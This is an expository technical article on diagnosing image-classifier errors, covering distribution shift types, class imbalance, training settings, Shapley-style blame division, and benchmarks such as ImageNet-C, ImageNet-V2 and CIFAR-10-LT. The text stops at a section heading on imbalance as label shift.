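# Distribution Shift, Class Imbalance and Training Settings as Causes of Image Classifier Failure

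## What does it mean to blame a classifier's failure on its data or on its training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training algorithm runs labelled example images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. If the finished classifier makes too many mistakes, its developers have to decide whether to fix the images they collected, the way they ran the training, or both. Collecting new images is usually slow and expensive, while another training run may take only computing time, so a wrong guess can waste much effort.

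Developers normally split their labelled images into three sets, whose roles Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, set out. The training set determines the weights. The validation set lets developers monitor progress during training and avoid overfitting, in which the network learns quirks of the training images that do not recur elsewhere. The test set comes out only after training, to measure performance on images the network has not seen. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of the N test images whose predicted label ŷ matches the correct label y:

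accuracy = (1/N) × (number of images i for which ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

The error rate is one minus the accuracy. Castro and colleagues warn that developers often reuse the same test set over many rounds of work, so information about it leaks into their choices and the measured error rate becomes too low. They also note that images that arrive after deployment come without correct labels, which makes the error rate in actual use difficult or impossible to measure.

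The training configuration is the set of choices made for a training run. Batch size is the number of images the algorithm processes before each weight update, and the learning rate scales that update. The optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into an update. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, which tends to limit overfitting. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, such as by flipping them or adding noise, without changing their labels. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and model size is the number of weights. The random seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different accuracies, although a seed is not a good or bad choice in the way a learning rate can be.

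### How the data can differ

Statisticians describe a source of labelled images by a probability distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution p(x, y) of images x and labels y can be factored as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). In the first factoring, p(x) is how common each kind of image is, and p(y | x) is how probable each label is for a given image. In the second, p(y) is the frequency of each class, and p(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. Distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between the training data and the data on which the classifier is tested or used. Its main types differ in which factor changes.

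In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Researchers can also produce covariate shift on purpose. CIFAR-10-C, for example, adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

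Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a skin-lesion classifier might be trained on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, then used in a clinic where melanoma is rare. Each kind of lesion looks the same as it did in training, and only the proportions have changed. Medical researchers call this prevalence shift.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same image gets a different label. Castro and colleagues describe an international project whose hospitals follow slightly different annotation policies or grading scales. A scan that one hospital grades as mild disease may count as moderate at another.

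The types are less separate than their definitions imply, because label shift also changes p(y | x), through Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambiguous lesion's appearance is four times as common among melanomas as among moles. If half of all lesions are melanomas, the probability that this one is a melanoma is 80%. If one lesion in ten is a melanoma, the probability falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), about 31%, and the best guess for the same photograph changes from melanoma to mole. Developers who know the new class frequencies can correct for this by weighting each training example by its class's test frequency divided by that class's training frequency.

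According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting and related methods can often partly correct covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift (a change in p(x | y)), because each leaves some part of the data-generating process stable. Concept shift has no comparable remedy, because when p(y | x) changes in an unknown way, the mapping the network learned is no longer correct. Castro and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that developers may have to relabel some of the images.

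The natural factoring depends on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist's visual verdict of "suspicious" would change, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, since in that case the disease causes both the label and the look of the lesion. Anyone diagnosing the classifier needs to know how the dataset was created, because the pixels alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

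Some test images belong to none of the classes a classifier can output, such as a photo of a meerkat given to a network trained only on apes and bears. Any label the network returns is wrong, and changing the training settings cannot add the correct class. The terminology for this case is inconsistent. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, treats new object categories under concept shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class. Treating new classes as a separate case is clearer, because label shift and concept shift, as defined above, concern classes already in the training data.

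Class imbalance is a property of the training set alone, in which some classes have many more examples than others. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, so a set whose largest class has 5,000 cats and whose smallest has 50 frogs has a ratio of 100. Researchers call a set "long-tailed" when a few classes are common and many are rare. A common example is CIFAR-10-LT, which they make by removing images from most classes of the CIFAR-10 training set.

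### What counts as a cause

To say that imbalance or a bad batch size "caused" a failure, one needs a definition of cause. A widely used one rests on intervention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains it, X is a cause of Y if changing X, by a process that affects Y in no other way, would change Y. The entry illustrates the need for that condition with a barometer. Low readings go together with storms, but moving the dial by hand does not bring a storm, because air pressure drives both. Classifiers offer the same trap. Suppose that networks trained with small batches turned out, across many projects, to be less accurate. Perhaps the teams behind them had little computer memory, and for that reason also trained smaller networks. To find the effect of batch size, someone has to retrain the same network on the same data with only the batch size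 changed, and compare the errors:

effect of a change from a to a′ = error(a′, B) − error(a, B)

B stands for the background, everything held fixed. The formula must include it because the effect of one cause can depend on the values of the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Sometimes a developer cannot change one factor while holding all the others fixed, and must choose which to hold. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 100 gives 500 weight updates per epoch and a batch size of 1,000 gives only 50. A developer comparing these batch sizes can therefore keep either the number of epochs or the number of updates constant, but not both. Either comparison is legitimate, but they are different interventions and may give different answers. Similarly, removing images from rare classes makes a training set smaller as well as imbalanced.

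A single low test score cannot by itself identify a cause, because nothing has been changed to see its effect. A score of 70% could come from fog on the test images, rare classes, a poor learning rate, or several of these together. More scores from the same network can rule out some causes but still leave more than one possible. For example, a high error on the training images points to underfitting, which means the network has failed to learn even the examples it was trained on. But Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *MD tree*, a paper on diagnosing trained networks, that high training error does not show whether the network is too small or was trained with poor optimizer settings.

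Knowing that the data shifted is not enough either. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a small mathematical example with a model that predicts y as φx, where φ is a fixed number, and pays the squared error. In one world x comes first and y is x plus random noise; in the other, y comes first and x is y plus noise. The average of whichever variable comes first then moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In both worlds the expected loss changes by exactly

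(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

With φ = 0.5 and an average that moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by 1 whether the inputs shift, as in the first world, or the labels shift, as in the second. The rise in loss therefore doesn't help identify which shift occurred. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution requires outside knowledge of how the data arose.

### Dividing the blame between interacting causes

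Now suppose the developers can run every experiment they want. They train the same network four times, once for each combination of balanced or imbalanced data and good or poor settings, and test all four versions on the same images. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Good settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 95% | 92% |
| Imbalanced training data | 85% | 70% |

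Accuracy falls by 25 points from the best case to the worst, but how much of that is attributed to the settings depends on which fault is introduced first. If the developers start from the best case and worsen the settings first, accuracy drops 3 points, from 95% to 92%, and the imbalance then lowers it by another 22. If they introduce the imbalance first, accuracy drops 10 points, and the poor settings then lower it by another 15. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two faults interact. The separate losses of 3 and 10 points add up to only 13, and the other 12 points are lost only when both faults are present.

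One could fix the order in which the factors are changed. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split a model's loss of performance between two kinds of shift by changing p(x) first and p(y | x) second. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it assigns the whole interaction to whichever factor comes second.

The main alternative is to average over all orders. This gives the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the example, the settings' share is (3 + 15)/2 = 9 points and the imbalance's share is (10 + 22)/2 = 16, for a total of 25. Each factor's share is the effect it has on its own, 3 or 10 points, plus half of the 12-point interaction.

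Researchers have applied the method to data and to training separately. Zhang and colleagues used it on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. They trained a model for each hospital, tested it at the other four, and divided each fall in accuracy between changes in p(x) and changes in p(y | x). They attributed most of the loss to p(x), that is, to covariate shift. The result fits earlier findings about which remedies work on this dataset, but nobody knows the true division, and the calculation assumes that the image causes the label. On the training side, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, start from a reference configuration, switch its settings to new values in every possible combination, and divide the change in performance among the settings. They hold the dataset fixed throughout, and observe that a setting's influence varies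 with the dataset's size and noise level. The table above covers combinations of data and training factors, which neither calculation does.

The Shapley value is a convention for dividing the interaction, and computing it reveals nothing more about the network. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call it "one way to allocate" a total. It is the only division that satisfies three axioms: factors with equal contributions get equal shares, a factor that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares add up when two payoffs are added. If any one axiom is dropped, other divisions become possible. The equal split of the 12 points follows from the axioms, and no experiment on the network could show that half was the right fraction.

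The average also discards information that a developer needs. If the table instead showed 86% for poor settings alone and 79% for imbalance alone, the faults would no longer interact, but the Shapley shares would still be 9 and 16. Better settings would then lift the 70% network by 9 points, rather than by 15 as in the original table. Wever and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value gives no insight into interactions, so they also compute separate interaction scores.

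The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay on heredity and environment, makes a more basic objection. He argues that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign each a quantity of the result. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not show how much of the wall each man built. This seems right about shares, but it does not affect the four accuracies, which are enough for a practical decision. A developer who has the 70% network gains 15 points by correcting only the settings and 22 by correcting only the imbalance. The imbalance is then the failure source, the factor whose correction would help most. Zhou and colleagues similarly define "room for improvement"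 as the fall in validation error from correcting one factor while the others stay as they are. These gains are not meant to add up to the total loss, and here they come to 37 points against a loss of 25.

### Sorting errors by the kind of image

Another approach is to classify individual mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) study how well a classifier's confidence scores flag its errors. They distinguish three sources of error. Inlier misclassifications occur on images drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Covariate shift covers images that differ from the training data but still belong to one of its classes, such as corrupted images or scans from another hospital's machine. New-class shift covers images that belong to none of the classes. For a classifier of apes and bears, an ape of a breed missing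 from the training set falls under covariate shift, while a meerkat or a house number falls under new-class shift.

Jaeger and colleagues list "poor model fitting" as a possible reason for inlier misclassifications, along with images that lack the evidence needed to recognise the object. In their scheme, bad training settings can therefore cause errors without any distribution shift. The scheme has no separate category for class imbalance, and a mistake on a rare class would count as an inlier misclassification whenever the test images follow the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues also observe that people can disagree about how much variation still counts as the same distribution, so the boundary between inliers and shifted images is partly a matter of judgement.

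The scheme suits their purpose, which is to make sure tests of confidence scores include every kind of image a classifier may be given. It is less suited to finding causes, because it sorts mistakes by where the image came from. Suppose a network trained with a poor learning rate misclassifies a foggy photograph of a bear. The mistake falls under covariate shift because of the fog, even if the same network would have recognised the bear had it been trained with a better learning rate.

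## What do shifted test sets measure?

To measure how much a distribution shift hurts a classifier, researchers take a finished network, leave its weights alone, and test it on two sets of images. One set resembles the training data and gives the in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The other differs from it in some way and gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The quantity of interest is the drop:

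drop = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

The drop in accuracy is easy to compute, but its cause is often hard to identify because two sets of photographs can differ in many ways at once. How hard it is depends largely on how the researchers made the second set.

### Corrupting a fixed set of images

The most controlled method is to damage existing test images by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. (Researchers commonly use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as a test set.) They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

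| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C consists of 75 damaged versions of the test set, covering 15 types of damage at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images.

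On CIFAR-10-C, researchers can simply average the error rate over all corruptions and severities, as *AugMix* (2019), a paper on an augmentation method, does. On ImageNet-C the usual score takes account of the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

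CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean of the 15 values, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it measures only the damage the corruption does:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

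The two scores can rank the same networks differently. ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE is 76.7. But its relative mCE is 105.0, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. ResNet-50 does better on foggy photographs because it does better on photographs in general. A low score on corrupted images may therefore have little to do with the corruption, so anyone diagnosing a failure also needs to check the clean score.

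Corrupting a fixed set of images comes close to the kind of intervention that the definition of a cause requires. The clean and foggy sets contain the same photographs with the same labels, so their class frequencies, camera angles and labelling mistakes are identical, and only the pixels that the program altered differ. If a network recognises a photograph but misclassifies its foggy copy, the fog made the difference for that network. One small impurity is that a noisy image is also slightly compressed, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Another is that the shift is a pure covariate shift only while the original label remains correct, which is doubtful if a severe corruption hides the object completely.

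The result also holds only for the corruptions in the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) compares ImageNet-C with a set of different corruptions. A network with ordinary training had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. A network trained with Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to patches of the training images, had 49.3% on ImageNet-C but 56.6% on the new set, so its advantage shrank from about nine points to one. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but allow other distortions. Training on a distortion that closely resembles a test corruption can apparently improve the score without making the network much more robust in general.

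### Collecting a new test set by the old procedure

Tests on corrupted images show how well a network classifies images with specified damage, but not how well it will classify ordinary new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested performance on new photographs by repeating the procedures that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets.

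For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark which candidates showed a given class. At least ten workers looked at each image. The share who marked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class. Workers also judged some of the original images, and the researchers picked ten new images per class whose selection frequencies matched the originals. These 10,000 images are called ImageNet-V2.

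Every network they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on a new CIFAR-10 test set. ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0% on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. Write S for the old test set, D for the distribution it came from, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and A for accuracy:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

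The bracket A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap. It is positive if researchers have overfitted to the test images by choosing models for years based on their scores on those images. The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new photographs. The remaining bracket is random sampling error. With 10,000 images, this error is at most about one point in either direction (at 95% confidence), so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

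A single network does not reveal how much of the rest is overfitting, so Recht and colleagues compared many. Later networks are the product of more tuning on the old test set. If that tuning had mostly fitted the old images, the later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old. The opposite happened. Across the ImageNet networks, accuracy followed a line (a pattern that a later section takes up):

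new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A network that scored 60% on the old set would score 46.4% on the new one, and a network that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so a 20-point gain on the old images corresponds to a gain of about 22 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old set corresponds to 1.69 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the test set was an unlikely explanation for the lower scores, although they acknowledge that this check would not detect overfitting that lowered every network's score by the same amount.

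That left the distribution gap. To see what might cause it, they built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, with stricter rules about selection frequency.

| How the new images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
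| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, as far as Recht and colleagues could tell from reviewing them by hand, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between the sets. The researchers attribute this to the networks failing to generalise to slightly harder images. This is plausible, but the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so ImageNet-V2, at 0.73, should have been slightly easier.

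### Why ImageNet-V2 was harder than it looked

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of this puzzle to the matching step. In the paper's analogy, every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the few coins from pile B that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they will land heads only about half the time when flipped again.

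Many of the Flickr candidates show their class poorly, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear an image is, so when a Flickr photograph and an ImageNet photograph both score 0.75, the Flickr photograph is more likely to be a mediocre image that scored too high by chance. Matching on this score therefore selects new images that are less clear on average than the old ones, even though the noise is not biased towards either set.

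In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect. They describe the clarity of the Flickr pool by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters α and β. With n workers per image, the new test set is a mixture:

share resembling ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

share resembling the unfiltered Flickr pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 4/14 (about 29%) of the new set resembles the unfiltered pool. More workers reduce this share, but no finite number removes it.

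To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. Average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Both figures are higher than the earlier ones, probably because they screened their workers for reliability. ImageNet-V2 was now about five points lower than the original instead of two points higher. They also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' annotations, using five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12% to 14%, as expected if noise is responsible.

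Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match the true selection frequencies of the original ImageNet reduces the estimated accuracy gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. By this estimate, selection bias accounts for about 8.1 points, or roughly 70% of the drop. The share depends on the statistical method. Two simpler corrections left gaps of 5.7 and 4.6 points, which attribute about 50% and 60% of the drop to the bias.

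The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09, so a gain on the old images no longer clearly brings a larger gain on the new ones. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, a real shift in the photographs, or further bias. One possible source of bias is that the original images satisfied workers in both periods, while the new images only had to satisfy workers in the later one.

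Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new set contained more of the less clear images, which is consistent with the claim that networks do worse on such images. The 11.7-point drop in accuracy is about three times as large as the drop caused by moving to equally clear new photographs.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) offers a rival explanation, attributing a substantial part of the drop to photographs that show several classes, where a network can name a real object and still be marked wrong. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cite an earlier estimate that 34.4% of ImageNet-V2 images have several valid labels, against 30.0% in ImageNet. This difference seems too small to explain most of the drop by itself. If networks were equally accurate on each kind of image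 in both sets, moving 4.4% of the images from one kind to the other could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. This explanation may also overlap with the selection bias, since workers could well disagree more about cluttered photographs.

### When the label is wrong

Some errors come from the test set itself. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, a complete relabelling of the ImageNet validation images, and finds that mistakes in the original labels carry over into derived test sets. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that about 5% of the images in a relabelling of 625 classes have no correct ImageNet label at all.

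Such labelling mistakes are most common among the images that networks most often misclassify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the validation images and checked their errors against ReImageNet. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers misclassified. These figures imply that roughly a fifth of the wrongly labelled images were misclassified by every classifier, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. On ImageNet-V2, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified had wrong labels.

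Guo shows that a test set made of images every network gets wrong will contain labelling mistakes as well as hard images. Only 11% of the 1,892 images were correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no network named a class that was present. The numbers depend on who does the relabelling. Under an older set of corrected labels, 15.7% of all the original labels are wrong, and the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of images.

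Wrong labels should distort corruption tests less than they distort new test sets. A mislabelled photograph has the same wrong label in its clean and foggy copies, so a network that identifies the object correctly will usually be marked wrong on both. The mistake lowers both scores but adds little to the difference between them. ImageNet-V2 has different photographs with their own labelling mistakes, so the effects of wrong labels may not cancel when its scores are compared with those on the original set.

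### Looking for patterns in the errors

Total accuracy does not indicate what the misclassified images have in common. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people describe all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images using sixteen factors, including pose, background, lighting, texture, object size and whether something blocks the object. An annotator marked how each image differed from three typical images of its class, which were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then kept only the factor that best fitted the annotator's written explanation for each image.

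They used these labels to study about 2,200 models. For each factor they computed an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 2 means the model makes mistakes twice as often on those images. For a vision transformer (a common type of network) with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for unusual texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories, such as a rare breed of dog. The model made few extra mistakes on objects in unusual poses. Other models had similar strengths and weaknesses, whatever their architecture, amount of training data or training method.

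Dividing by the overall error rate hides any improvement that reduces all error rates by the same proportion, so the ratios do not show that training hardly matters and that the images are to blame. In an invented example, a poorly trained network misclassifies 40% of all images and 60% of those with unusual texture. Better training lowers these rates to 20% and 30%. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, although better training has halved the errors on images with unusual texture.

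The factors are also only associated with the models' mistakes. No one changed a photograph's texture while keeping everything else the same, so texture may stand in for something else that the same images share, such as label errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the best models do worst. The models' mistakes may not result from distribution shift either. The factors were about as common in the training images as in the validation images, so most of these mistakes would be inlier misclassifications in the scheme of Jaeger and colleagues.

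In one experiment, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained several networks at different strengths of augmentation. Randomly altering the colours of training images made networks more robust to unusual colour and brightness but less robust to unusual pose. Random cropping made them more robust to unusual pose and partly visible objects but less robust to small objects. The pattern of failures therefore depends on at least one training setting, even though it looks similar across a large collection of models.

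### Changing the strength of a shift

Computer corruptions offer precise control but look artificial, while collected photographs are realistic but differ in many ways. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, try to combine control and realism by using an image generator. They add a small set of adjustable weights to the generator for each class and each kind of shift, and multiply these weights by a number s:

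generator weights = original weights + s × added weights

For example, raising s increases the amount of snow in a scene while keeping its layout roughly the same. CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are changes of style (such as cartoon, painting or tattoo) and six are weather conditions. For each image, the failure point is the smallest s at which a classifier gets the label wrong.

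Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking can depend on the strength of the shift. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength, which a single average across strengths would hide. Under snow, failures increase gradually with strength, but in the cartoon style many occur at a strength of about s = 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may switch at that point to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these answers are defensible, because the shift has changed which label is reasonable as well as how the image looks.

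The control is imperfect because the generator learned from web images in which snow appears with certain backgrounds and objects, so adding snow may also add some of these. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that failures "cannot always be solely attributed" to the intended shift. They had to filter out images in which the object had turned into something else, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images still did not show their class.

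This difficulty is greater in real data, because several shifts often occur together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from new camera locations and the number of images per species is uneven. In experiments with more than 100,000 models, they found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, the easier ones tended to add little to the drop. The drops measured for each shift alone therefore cannot simply be added up to predict the drop in a real deployment.

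### Is ImageNet-C still out-of-distribution?

A corruption test assumes that the network has not learned from similar corruptions. This assumption was reasonable when networks trained only on ImageNet. Many now train on huge web-scraped collections, such as LAION, which contain plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for these networks.

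They give three kinds of evidence. They easily found similar images by searching LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms. The networks they tested also all had similarly high accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Finally, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ in the features that a network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test set, LAION-C.

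The accuracy evidence is the weakest, since a test set can be easy either because networks have become more robust or because they have seen such images before, and Li and colleagues recognise both possibilities. The search results are more direct evidence. A test set of only foggy photographs still has a different p(x) from the web, where fog is occasional, but a network trained on web images has had foggy examples to learn from, so a high score no longer shows that it can handle something new. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C still test this for a network trained only on clean ImageNet or CIFAR-10 images.

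LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six that rarely occur online, including rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, and breaking it into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people on these images. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the corruptions, though people did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Networks can therefore classify images with some corruptions that were probably absent from their training data.

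### What testing a fixed network leaves open

Each drop described so far comes from testing one network, with fixed weights, on two sets of images. In the earlier notation for causal effects, the test images change from a to a′, and the training run is part of the background B. The drop is a real effect of the images on that network, but it doesn't show what would have happened with another background.

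Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network scores 95% on clean images and 75% on foggy ones, and that a second network, trained on the same data with a better learning rate, scores 95% and 87%. Fog lowers the first network's accuracy by 20 points and the second's by only 8. The first network's scores alone don't show whether a better learning rate would reduce the drop.

Li and colleagues also took a trained network and trained it further on ordinary ImageNet images with LAION-C's distortions added. On the LAION-C test images, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% for vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% for stickers. The distorted pictures evidently still contained enough information to recognise many of the objects, and the original network had not learned to use it. Because this experiment changed the training images, it does not show whether better settings would have helped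 a network trained on the original ones.

Dünkel and colleagues come closer to isolating the training method by comparing vision transformers that had the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images. One that learned from the labels throughout had a relative corruption error of 0.926 on CNS-Bench, while another that first learned from the images without labels, using a method called DINO, had an error of 0.636. Recht and colleagues tried retuning the training settings to remedy the drop on their new test sets, but found that this could not account for its size. Training choices may therefore matter much more for some shifts than for others.

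To find out which case applies, a developer has to train at least one more network and test both networks on the same clean and shifted test sets. The clean scores are necessary because in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy tend to rise together. The developer also has to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

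## How does class imbalance cause errors, and is it a kind of distribution shift?

Researchers usually study class imbalance by changing the training set and keeping the test images fixed, the reverse of how they study distribution shift.

### How researchers make CIFAR-10-LT

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. To make the long-tailed version, CIFAR-10-LT, researchers choose an imbalance ratio ρ and let the class sizes fall exponentially. If there are K classes, numbered k = 0 to K−1, and the largest has n_max images, then class k has

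n_k = n_max × ρ^(−k/(K−1))

With K = 10, n_max = 5,000 and ρ = 10, each class is about 77% as large as the one before it. Rounded down, the sizes are:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 3,871 | 2,997 | 2,320 | 1,796 | 1,391 | 1,077 | 834 | 645 | 500 |

The total falls from 50,000 images to about 20,400. With ρ = 100, the smallest class has 50 images and the total is about 12,400.

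Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, experimented on long-tailed CIFAR sets, and many later papers have done the same. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT and tested it on the original, balanced validation images. Its error rate was 13.61% at a ratio of 10 and 29.64% at a ratio of 100. (A later section covers MD tree's test on CIFAR-10-LT.)

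Imbalance may not account for all of that increase, because the training set at a ratio of 100 is also about 40% smaller. The control for this is a balanced set of the same total size. For the set in the table, that means about 2,043 images per class. The total loss then splits into two parts:

error(long-tailed) − error(full) = [error(long-tailed) − error(small balanced)] + [error(small balanced) − error(full)]

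The long-tailed set and the small balanced set have the same number of images, so comparing them measures the effect of dividing images unevenly among classes. Comparing the small balanced set with the full set measures the effect of having fewer images.

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, compared two kinds of imbalance on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In some training sets, class sizes fell in equal steps from the largest to the smallest. In others, half the classes were common and half were rare. At the same imbalance ratio, both kinds contain the same number of images, but performance fell much more when half the classes were rare. The total number of images therefore can't fully explain the drop in performance. Shorter training can't explain the difference between the two kinds,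 because every network for a given dataset received the same number of weight updates.

Buda and colleagues also tried undersampling, which cuts every class to the size of the smallest. This usually did worse than leaving the imbalance alone, but it sometimes did better when many classes were rare. Undersampling adds no images of the rare classes, so in those cases the excess of common images must itself have been harmful. *Weak-supervision for Deep Representation Learning under Class Imbalance* (2018) reports a similar result from a preliminary experiment, in which a smaller balanced version of CIFAR-10 gave better results than a larger imbalanced one.

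### When imbalance is also label shift

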